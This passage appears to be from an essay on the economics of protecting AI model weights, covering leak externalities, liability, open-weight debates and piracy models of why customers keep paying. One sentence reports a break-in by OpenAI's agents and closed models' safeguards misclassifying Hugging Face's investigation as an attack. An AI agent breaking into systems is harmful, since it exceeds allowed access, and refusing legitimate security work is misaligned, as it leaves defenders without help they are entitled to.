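The developer counts only its own losses. Suppose a leak would cost it $100 million and do another $300 million of harm to other people. The lock in the example costs $9 million and prevents an expected $12 million of total damage, so the public would want it. But only $3 million of that damage would fall on the developer, so the developer would not buy the lock. Making developers liable for harm to others, or requiring a minimum standard of protection, could correct this. Liability works less well if the harm exceeds the developer's assets.

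A developer can also be willing to spend more on protection than that protection is worth to society. Some of the profit it loses to a rival goes to its customers through lower prices. If $350 million of a $500 million loss went to customers in this way, and nobody else suffered, the loss to society would be $150 million. The lock would then prevent only $4.5 million of expected damage to society, although the developer would be willing to pay $9 million for it. This argument has a limit, because a developer that expects rivals to take its models may not spend the money to train the next one.

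Wider access can do good as well as harm. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that open weights help defenders find and repair flaws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

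This disagreement is about weights that an owner chooses to publish. Theft is a worse way to get the benefits of publication, because a thief who keeps the copy secret gives defenders nothing, and a public leak happens without the testing or warning that a planned release could include.

### Where the comparison with piracy still works

Technical protection on model weights burdens honest customers but not a thief who breaks it, much as copy protection did with software. A developer should therefore be as suspicious as a software publisher of any protection whose benefits are hard to show, particularly when the model has good open alternatives.

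The piracy models also explain why customers keep paying after a leak. In Shy and Thisse's model, people buy a program when its support is worth at least the price. A leaked AI model adds the cost of running it, *r*, so a customer with a free copy would still pay for the official service whenever

*p* ≤ *s* + *r*

Support, *s*, now includes updates, reliable machines and a licence that the customer's lawyers accept. For a company without its own chips, *s* and *r* could easily exceed the price when added together. A developer can raise *s* by releasing better models and improving its service, which helps honest customers instead of burdening them. This is a good strategy against hobbyists and ordinary businesses with a leaked copy, but not against a rival with its own data centres or a government that wants the weights for something the developer would never sell.
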